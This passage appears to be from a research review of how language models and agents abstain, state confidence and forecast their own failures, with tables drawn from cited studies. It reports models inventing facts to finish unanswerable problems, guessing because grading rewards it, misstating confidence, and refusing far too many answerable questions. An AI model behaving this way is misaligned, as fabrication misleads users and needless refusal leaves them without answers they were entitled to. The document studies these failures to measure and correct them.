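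Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even in maths and science, the focus of such training. When one of the models was allowed to reason at greater length, it solved more problems, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

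The Tülu 3 series of models helps locate the cause because its developers released a version after each stage of training. Training the models to imitate example responses and learn from people's preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced it.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and only two pairs isolate the effect of reasoning. Newer open models still answer many unanswerable questions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) computed a score at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, that is positive when the model leans towards answering. The score's sign matched the model's actual behaviour in 97.6% of cases. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, and larger models in a family usually separated them better. Yet it was positive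 for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in a Qwen model to 41% in a smaller Gemma model. A stricter cut-off would catch some of these but also refuse more answerable questions. Part of the problem is therefore a badly placed threshold, which in this case nobody deliberately chose.

### Detecting the flaw and answering anyway

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, reasoned about maths problems altered to have no solution, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but four of the five models did so less than half the time. In some failures, the model invented a fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and used it to produce a complete solution. In others, it kept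 reasoning until it hit the limit of 10,000 tokens, often after writing that something was missing.

The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at many points and prompted them for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning had run to the limit, interrupting it could produce a correct "I don't know". The researchers also trained simple linear classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers distinguished altered problems from intact ones with over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

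The interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that has to answer many times has many chances to say "I don't know". And when Liu and colleagues asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the request itself revealed that it was. The classifiers are better evidence, although they were trained on 2,000 pairs of problems from the same collection and may partly have learned to recognize the wording of altered problems.

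In the most convincing result, Liu and colleagues used a classifier to monitor the models' reasoning and steered them towards abstaining when it detected a flawed problem. Abstention on flawed problems rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest. No model lost more than 2.5 points of accuracy on intact problems. The reasoning therefore contained a usable signal that a problem was flawed, but the models often did not act on it without steering.

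A question can include every fact needed to answer it and still be too hard for the model. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found, in models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, that the signal that an answer is wrong differs from the signal that a question has no answer. This resembles the earlier distinction between detecting errors and detecting novelty. A model that learns to spot defective questions may therefore be just as likely as before to guess at hard ones.

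### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess instead of abstaining because of how researchers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore trains it to guess. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining.

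The errors begin earlier, when a base model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if its training text contains them. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward that answer.

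Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. They choose a confidence target t and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper's figure of 2 is an error), and 9 points for t = 0.9. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining.

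The way answers are graded can reverse how models rank. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's article accompanying the paper, reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below apply the penalties to these results.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
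| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model's abstentions also seem well chosen. If o4-mini had abstained at random as often as the newer model, it would have answered about 12% of questions correctly and 36% incorrectly. But a model that refused every question would score zero in every row of the table and beat both models wherever errors carried a penalty. When the newer model answered, it was right only 46% of the time. Neither model had been told of any penalty, so the table cannot show whether they would have adjusted to one.

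### Stating the penalty in the prompt

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models' choices to answer or abstain match the confidence they state. The prompts offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a stated penalty for a wrong answer, which varied up to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 91% confidence, and with a penalty of 100, only above 99%. The researchers also asked the models how confident they were.

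Raising the penalty hardly changed the models' stated confidence, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right. But it also hardly changed their decisions, and they kept answering almost every question. Explicitly instructing them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

Wang and colleagues then used the correct threshold on each model's stated confidence, rather than the model's own choice, to decide whether it should answer, and recalculated the score. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by one plus the penalty so that they can be compared across penalties.

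| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |

All ten models in the study scored higher with the external threshold, but none reached zero, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because its stated confidence was so low that the threshold rejected nearly all its answers. Most of the gain therefore came from answering less, and the answers that passed the threshold still lost points overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful confidence signals and fail to use them. The models do fail to act on their confidence, but calling it useful goes too far for this exam. On questions this hard,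 their confidence is too inflated to be worth acting on, given the penalties for wrong answers. The threshold also helped on two easier tests, where the models were right more often.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose therefore requires more than announcing a penalty for errors. Training must also penalize errors, because models trained without such a penalty are unlikely to respond when a prompt announces one.

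### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus (q − 1)² if right or q² if wrong

The subtracted part is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

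The second term disappears when the model states its true chance of success, so accurate confidence is the best policy. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best to pick the answer most likely to be right. A model could instead stay perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence, but that scores 0, which is less than any answer with some chance of success and accurate confidence. Not all scoring rules have this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and accurate confidence scores 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the deliberate mistake would score higher.

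Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration reward cut the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy was only one percentage point lower.

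Both models were then tested on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. The model trained with the ordinary reward was worse calibrated than the untrained base model, with an ECE of 0.46 against 0.40. The calibration reward helped on this unfamiliar material, giving an ECE of 0.21, but that was still seven times the error on HotpotQA. The AUROC was 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA. As with the question-answering models described earlier, the confidence scores remained about as good at ranking answers but became much less accurate as probabilities.

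*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reasoning model should state its confidence both before and after it reasons, because it can only judge a particular solution once it has produced one. Before that, it can only judge whether it tends to solve this sort of problem. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times during training and succeeds six times. CALIBER rewards the first confidence estimate for being close to 75% in all eight attempts, and the second for being close to 100% in the six successes and 0% in the two failures.

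Two models were trained on maths problems with numerical answers and tested on three unfamiliar sets of questions: GPQA (expert-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). Each table cell shows results for the starting model and then after CALIBER, using the confidence stated after reasoning.

| Test | 7 billion: ECE | 7 billion: AUROC | 30 billion: ECE | 30 billion: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
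| Maths, as in training | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved everywhere, and the larger model also ranked its answers better, so the gains transferred from maths to quite different subjects. However, calibration can improve without a model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell by more than three quarters while its AUROC did not change, so the model had only become less confident in general.

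The larger model had learned some caution from maths, but far too little for SimpleQA, where both models answered only about 5% of questions correctly. Its ECE of 0.399 implies that its stated confidence averaged around 45%.

The two-part design seems to matter for unfamiliar questions. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, the ECE was higher on all three unfamiliar tests for both models. But a simpler method with a single confidence estimate ranked the larger model's answers slightly better on all three, so the two-part design mainly makes the stated confidence more accurate. CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence, but someone else must set the threshold below which it abstains.

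### Training the decision itself

Another approach is to reward abstention directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an intermediate value c for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". When the chance of success is above c, attempting the task has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

Standard training on this reward can lead a model to abstain on nearly every task. Suppose abstaining earns c = 0.4 and the model solves 20% of its tasks early in training. Attempts then earn only 0.2 on average, so training pushes the model to abstain. Once it abstains nearly every time, it makes almost no attempts to learn from, so it doesn't improve and keeps abstaining. Arora and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model this way with c at 0.4, and it ended up abstaining on every training problem.

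They replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) log(chance of success) + c log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so a model that always abstains comes under strong pressure to try again. The same pressure also leads the model to attempt some problems where its chance of success is below c. If a model would solve a problem with chance s whenever it tried, calculus shows that the formula is highest when the model always tries if s ≥ c, and tries a share (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time if s < c. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the model should attempt 40% of such problems, whereas Chow's rule would have it attempt none.

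Arora and colleagues trained one model on maths at five levels of c, each with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult American maths competition, switching from the least to the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not find this response to instructions in models without such training. If the model never abstained under the least cautious instruction, the share of its answers that were right rose from about one in five to about two thirds, still short of the 80% that the most cautious setting was supposed to require.

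Evidence is mixed on whether such caution carries over to other subjects. When Arora and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench, its F1 score, which balances missed abstentions against needless ones, rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. A comparable assistant model scored 0.590. Some of this gain may come from the instruction alone, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a suitable system prompt already increases abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports transfer beyond the trained subjects, with the largest gains in maths, the subject closest to its training. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) fitted a small external network that predicts from a model's internal state whether its reasoning will succeed. The network worked nearly as well on a second dataset as on the one it was trained on, but both datasets covered maths.

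*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found much less transfer. It trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to abstain on questions about facts that change over time, then tested them on common sense, general knowledge and reading. Abstention learned by imitating good examples carried over only partly, and reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. The studies differ in their rewards, models and subjects, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. None of them shows a model trained to abstain in one field keeping a chosen error rate in another.

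### Better answers or better abstentions

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors simply because the training taught it to answer better. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found a way to separate the two. If a model starts with error rate r₀ and ends up answering a share k of the questions, its final error rate among those answers is

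r₀/k − A − ((1 − k)/k) × D

A is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 20 questions, 16 of which it originally got wrong, and corrects 4 of its other errors. Then k is 0.8, A is 4/80 or 0.05, and D is 16/20 or 0.8, so the error rate is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.25. Counting directly gives the same rate, since 20 errors remain among 80 answers.

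Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers with 1 point, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. They compared it with the original models plus an external threshold, set so that both answered the same share of questions. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for a cruder threshold on token probabilities. A comparison with only the cruder threshold would have made TruthRL look much better at identifying when to abstain. TruthRL's advantage was in A, at about 5 points.

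One alternative to rewarding abstention during training, as TruthRL does, is to train a model purely for accuracy and then add an external confidence estimator fitted to the model's internal activity. This approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. It also let the user choose how often the model should answer, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its answer rate by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

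This makes it hard to treat gains from abstention training as evidence of self-knowledge rather than competence, because much of the gain is competence. However, the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered only factual questions, and an estimator fitted to marked answers on such questions may not work on other kinds. On Llama, accuracy training also weakened the model's own confidence signals, so anyone relying on those signals without refitting an estimator could have ended up worse off.

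### Refusing too much

A test that counts only missed abstentions would give full marks to a model that refused every question. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the models they tested seldom abstained needlessly, so this was a minor concern for those models, but it matters more once developers train models to be cautious. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) checks for needless abstention by posing each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it. A model that abstains both times gets credit only for the version without the right answer.

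The losses can be large. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before the training. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, one model trained this way answered just 15% of PopQA questions, and about 26% of those answers were still wrong. The original model with a semantic-entropy threshold did slightly better at the same answer rate, so declining the other 85% brought R-Tuning no gain in accuracy over the threshold. The loss on AIME was only 3.1 points, but if the bold version never abstained, that is about one in seven of the problems it could solve.

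How much a refusal inconveniences the user also depends on what it contains. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply that asks for missing information, such as a dog's weight, as an abstention, but the user can supply that in one more message. *Abstain-R1* trains models to add this kind of clarification when they refuse. This helps when a question lacks a fact the user can supply. If a well-posed question is too hard for the model, the user has nothing to add and is left without an answer.

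## Whether agents can predict their own failures

When a language model answers a question, its confidence applies to a single answer. An AI agent built on the same model may take dozens of actions towards a goal, such as searching a program's files, editing them and running tests. A forecast of its success has to account for the whole sequence, including actions the agent has not chosen yet.

An agent can predict failure before it starts a task, while it works or after it finishes. An early prediction can prevent a hopeless attempt, and one made partway through can let the agent stop before it wastes more time or does damage. A prediction made at the end can only warn the user about the result.

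### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of such tasks. At 97% per step, it completes only 22%. An agent that estimates its per-step reliability at 99% when it is 97% is therefore overconfident by 2 percentage points about each step and by 39 about the whole task.

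Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation may be too pessimistic. If the second agent repaired two thirds of its mistakes, it would be back at 61%. But one mistake can also lead to others. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast real events and update their forecasts over time, some agents came to treat reasons and lessons in their own earlier notes as established fact, then made overconfident errors. Each later step may be sound given the notes, so confidence in individual steps does not reveal the problem.

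One way to forecast whether an agent will succeed is to multiply together its stated confidences in each step. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.1. With the simplest prompt, the product separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Random numbers did just as well, at 0.92, because failed runs were longer and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. The paper's formula also takes a root that should cancel most of this effect, but its reported figures fit a plain product. On simulated shopping tasks, the stated confidences did somewhat better than random numbers, at 0.78 against 0.71.

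### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested forecasts on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. Three models attempted the tasks, and for each, a second agent based on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run tests. When it gave an estimate before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing code. When it gave one afterwards, it also saw the proposed changes (the patch). In another version, the prompt told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

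| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, after the attempt | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

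All three models were far too optimistic. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could differ very little between easy and hard tasks. Always forecasting the model's actual success rate, regardless of the task, would have given a better Brier score than any of the forecasts in the table. However, an agent would need graded results from similar tasks to know that rate.

Forecasts made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than forecasts made afterwards, even though they were based on less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent first gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact name that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but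 the patch failed.

None of these before-and-after differences was statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. The pattern appeared in all three models, but they worked on the same 100 tasks, so this is weaker support than three separate experiments would be. Only one of the seven reported intervals, the one for Claude after looking for bugs, lies entirely above 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

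Looking for bugs improved calibration in all three models. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so the new prompt only made it less confident overall. Ordinary recalibration would have worked better, with an ECE of 0.01. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on successful patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failed patches suggest that the search helped these two models tell failed patches from successful ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the price of a forecast from $0.23 to $0.52.

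The models might have favoured their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that models' advance forecasts are somewhat informative. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models were not generally better at this, though successive Claude models seemed to become both less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks.

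### Doubt along the way

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts when a run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Average confidence fell as the work went on, from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the fall was little help in identifying runs that were going wrong. The only statistically significant relation between the fall and the outcome was for Claude, whose confidence fell more when it succeeded (46 points on average) than when it failed (38 points).

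Claude's forecasts nevertheless became better calibrated, with ECE falling from 0.31 at the first checkpoint to 0.21 at the last, because they fell from far above its 27% success rate to somewhat below it. Meanwhile, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Calibration alone would have wrongly suggested that the agent was getting better at predicting whether it would succeed. Gemini's results were more encouraging, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

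Barkan and colleagues found that confidence rose instead of falling. They had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models work on about 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and state their confidence after every action. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their tasks by likelihood of success after finishing than after the first action, and models trained to reason did no better than the others. The two studies' results may differ because each agent here rated its own run, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent watch it.

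On research tasks, failures are much easier to predict at the end of a run than partway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agents' final stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. None of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining several signals did not help.

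Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, where an agent abandons one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. An agent's confidence in a search it later drops is mostly unrelated to whether its final answer is right. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. The explanation is plausible, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, and that could also explain the rise.

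The contrast with software probably comes from what the agents could check. An agent that has found a person who meets every condition in a question has good evidence that its answer is right. The agents that reviewed patches had to judge whether the code would pass tests they could not see or run.

Early forecasts may also be poor because developers have rarely trained agents to make them. During reinforcement learning, an agent attempts the same task many times, so developers can use the outcomes as labels for its confidence at each step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that this training gave a weak agent a reliable early signal of failure in several environments. In principle, it could also teach an agent how often it recovers from a bad start, which the agent can't learn from any single step.

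### Acting on a forecast that is too high

Barkan and colleagues tested models' decisions by offering them paid work. Each contract was a Python task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. A model received nine offers one at a time, could accept or decline each, and learned the result of each task it accepted. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything and declining everything both had an expected profit of zero.

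The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. Nearly all the decisions fit a rule of accepting a contract when the forecast chance of success exceeded some threshold. Maximizing expected profit would mean a threshold of 50%, but the models were risk-averse and used higher ones. A threshold of 70% would mean that losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7/0.3). But the forecasts were so inflated that many models still accepted too much work.

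The penalty for a failed contract never changed in this experiment, so it shows that the models used a threshold but not whether they would raise it if the penalty were larger. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding by Wang and colleagues, described in the previous section, that models kept answering however large the penalty for errors. The prompt also asked for the forecast and the decision in a single line, which made it easy to keep the two consistent.

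Some models learned from failure. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of later ones and earned more, although it had not become better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. In an invented example, an agent earns a dollar for each contract it completes and loses a dollar for each it fails. It can complete 50 of 100 contracts, including 35 of the 50 it is most confident about. With the same ranking, it earns nothing if it accepts all 100 and 35 − 15 = 20 dollars if it accepts only those top 50. Experience corrected Sonnet's threshold for accepting contracts, much as labelled examples from new conditions would after a distribution shift. Sonnet had to make mistakes to correct its threshold, which is acceptable when each mistake costs a dollar.

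Training can also target the decision to attempt a task. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models to choose, before answering, between attempting a question and passing it to a stronger model. The researchers first had each model try every question five times to see what it could solve, then rewarded choices that matched those results. Their measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to the two choices, so a model that attempts everything scores badly. On maths, training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 without making the model worse at solving problems.

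Some of this carried over to other subjects. The same model trained only on science scored 0.63 on programming problems, compared with 0.41 for the untrained model, which attempted all of them. The trained model still attempted 89% of the problems, although a single attempt succeeded only 68% of the time.

The choices also reflected more than general difficulty. After Yang and colleagues controlled for another model's success on each programming problem, the choices still correlated with the model's own success at 0.22 to 0.32. With the model's own success controlled for instead, the correlation with the other model's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. One comparison model is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but this is better evidence of self-knowledge than the earlier P(IK) experiments provided. The evidence comes from single questions, however, so it doesn't show whether such training would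 work for tasks with many steps.

An agent can also fail because the user left something out of the request, and a low confidence score does not show whether the cause is a missing detail or a hard task. Matsnev therefore had agents report, at each step, both their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete. If the doubt reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user. In a test on household tasks, half of the requests lacked a detail, such as which object to move. Reporting doubt raised the F1 score for asking at the right times from 0.39 to 0.68, averaged over five models. On shopping tasks, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

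These gains are less impressive because an agent that asked about every request would get an F1 score of 0.67, close to the first result and well above the second. It would catch all the incomplete requests and be right half the time. Reporting the extra number also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed from 28.6% to 27.0% across all the tests, apparently because they used more of their reasoning to judge whether the request was complete.

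### Two years of agents

A study that follows agents across model generations can show whether these problems are fading. Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- *Consistency*: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- *Robustness*: it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases a request.
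- *Predictability*: its confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- *Safety*: it rarely breaks its rules, and does little harm when it does.

The agents completed tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which covers general tasks such as web research. They rated their confidence after finishing. Over the 24 months, calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

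Higher success rates can explain part of the improvement in calibration, as with the newer models on Humanity's Last Exam. The study treats its metrics as independent of accuracy, but its overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. For an agent that always states 100% confidence, that score would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 if it completed 90% of tasks instead of 60%. The trend on τ-bench is also based on only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded 24 others that had errors such as wrong answer keys. Including those tasks made the agents look more overconfident, since some had confidently done the right thing but were marked wrong.

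All the models still gave inconsistent results when they repeated the same task, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. If an agent completes a task in three of five identical attempts, its best possible forecast for each attempt is a 60% chance of success, and it cannot identify the two that will fail.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but rephrasing a request could still make them fail. Self-knowledge could make up for this weakness only if an agent's confidence fell on the rephrased requests it got wrong. The study's twelve metrics don't measure this, because they score robustness and predictability separately. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, reports that models have particular trouble predicting task difficulty in hard or unfamiliar settings. Even when a model contains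 useful information about whether it will succeed, it often fails to change its behaviour.

### The newest models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and complete many more tasks, which by itself changes the overconfidence figures.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to predict how long a task would take, not whether they would succeed. The agents' forecasts were mostly too high, whereas people more often guess too low. When asked how long a finished run had taken, the agents relied heavily on clocks and timestamps. Without such cues, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. There appear to be no published measurements of how well Astra or Fable 5.1 can distinguish their successes from their failures on long tasks.

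## Who takes over, and at what cost

Even an agent that predicted its own failures perfectly would leave those tasks undone. The fallback premise is that leaving them undone is safe and affordable. Whether that is true depends largely on who takes over and how many cases they can handle.

### From abstaining to deferring

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty. This works when no one has to make the decision after the system abstains, but a patient still needs a diagnosis and a bail hearing still needs a ruling. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) therefore replaces the fixed penalty with the loss from the next person's decision, an approach it calls learning to defer. Ordinary abstention is the special case in which that person's expected loss is the same for every input.

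The paper's example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the unpigmented kind. If the model deferred based only on its own confidence, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. If y is the correct answer and m is the expert's answer, the system should defer when

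P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x)

The model should defer when the expert is more likely to be right about an input than the model is. A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer if the expert's chance is 65%, and a model with a 95% chance should defer if the expert's is 98%. If we count each consultation as 0.05 of an error, the expert's chance has to be at least 5 percentage points higher to justify deferring, so the model should answer in the second case too.

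Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra label, which the network learns to choose on examples the expert got right. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets a small model specialize in cases the expert finds hard. But the model may then be worse at the cases it hands over, which matters if the expert is unavailable.

### When the expert's accuracy changes too

Both probabilities in the rule come from past cases, and a shift can make both wrong. Suppose that on one kind of scan the model is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 90%, so the system defers. The hospital then buys a new scanner. The model's accuracy falls to 70%, but the accuracy of the radiologist, who has never seen such images, falls to 60%. The model should now answer. If the system correctly lowers its estimate of the model's accuracy but keeps the old estimate for the radiologist, it will still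 defer, and by a wider margin than before. To correct this mistake, it has to update the radiologist's estimate too.

Much of the theory leaves this problem out. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, assumes a fixed distribution of cases and lists changes in experts' behaviour among the things it does not model.

Experts' performance can also change while the cases stay the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how readily it defers. In tests with simulated drifting experts, it outperformed deferral that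 ignored time. The system learns about the expert only from deferred cases that someone later verified, so if it stops deferring, it gets no more evidence about whether the expert has recovered. The method also assumes that the task itself does not change, so it is not designed for changes such as a new scanner.

### A review budget

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and its human reviewers can check 500. It flags 4% of cases (400) for review on familiar data and 30% (3,000) after a shift. Assume the system would get a quarter of the flagged cases wrong both before and after the shift, and that reviewers correct every error they see.

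If the company keeps the threshold, 2,500 cases are still waiting at the end of the first day. After five days the backlog is 12,500, which would take the reviewers 25 days to clear even if no new cases arrived.

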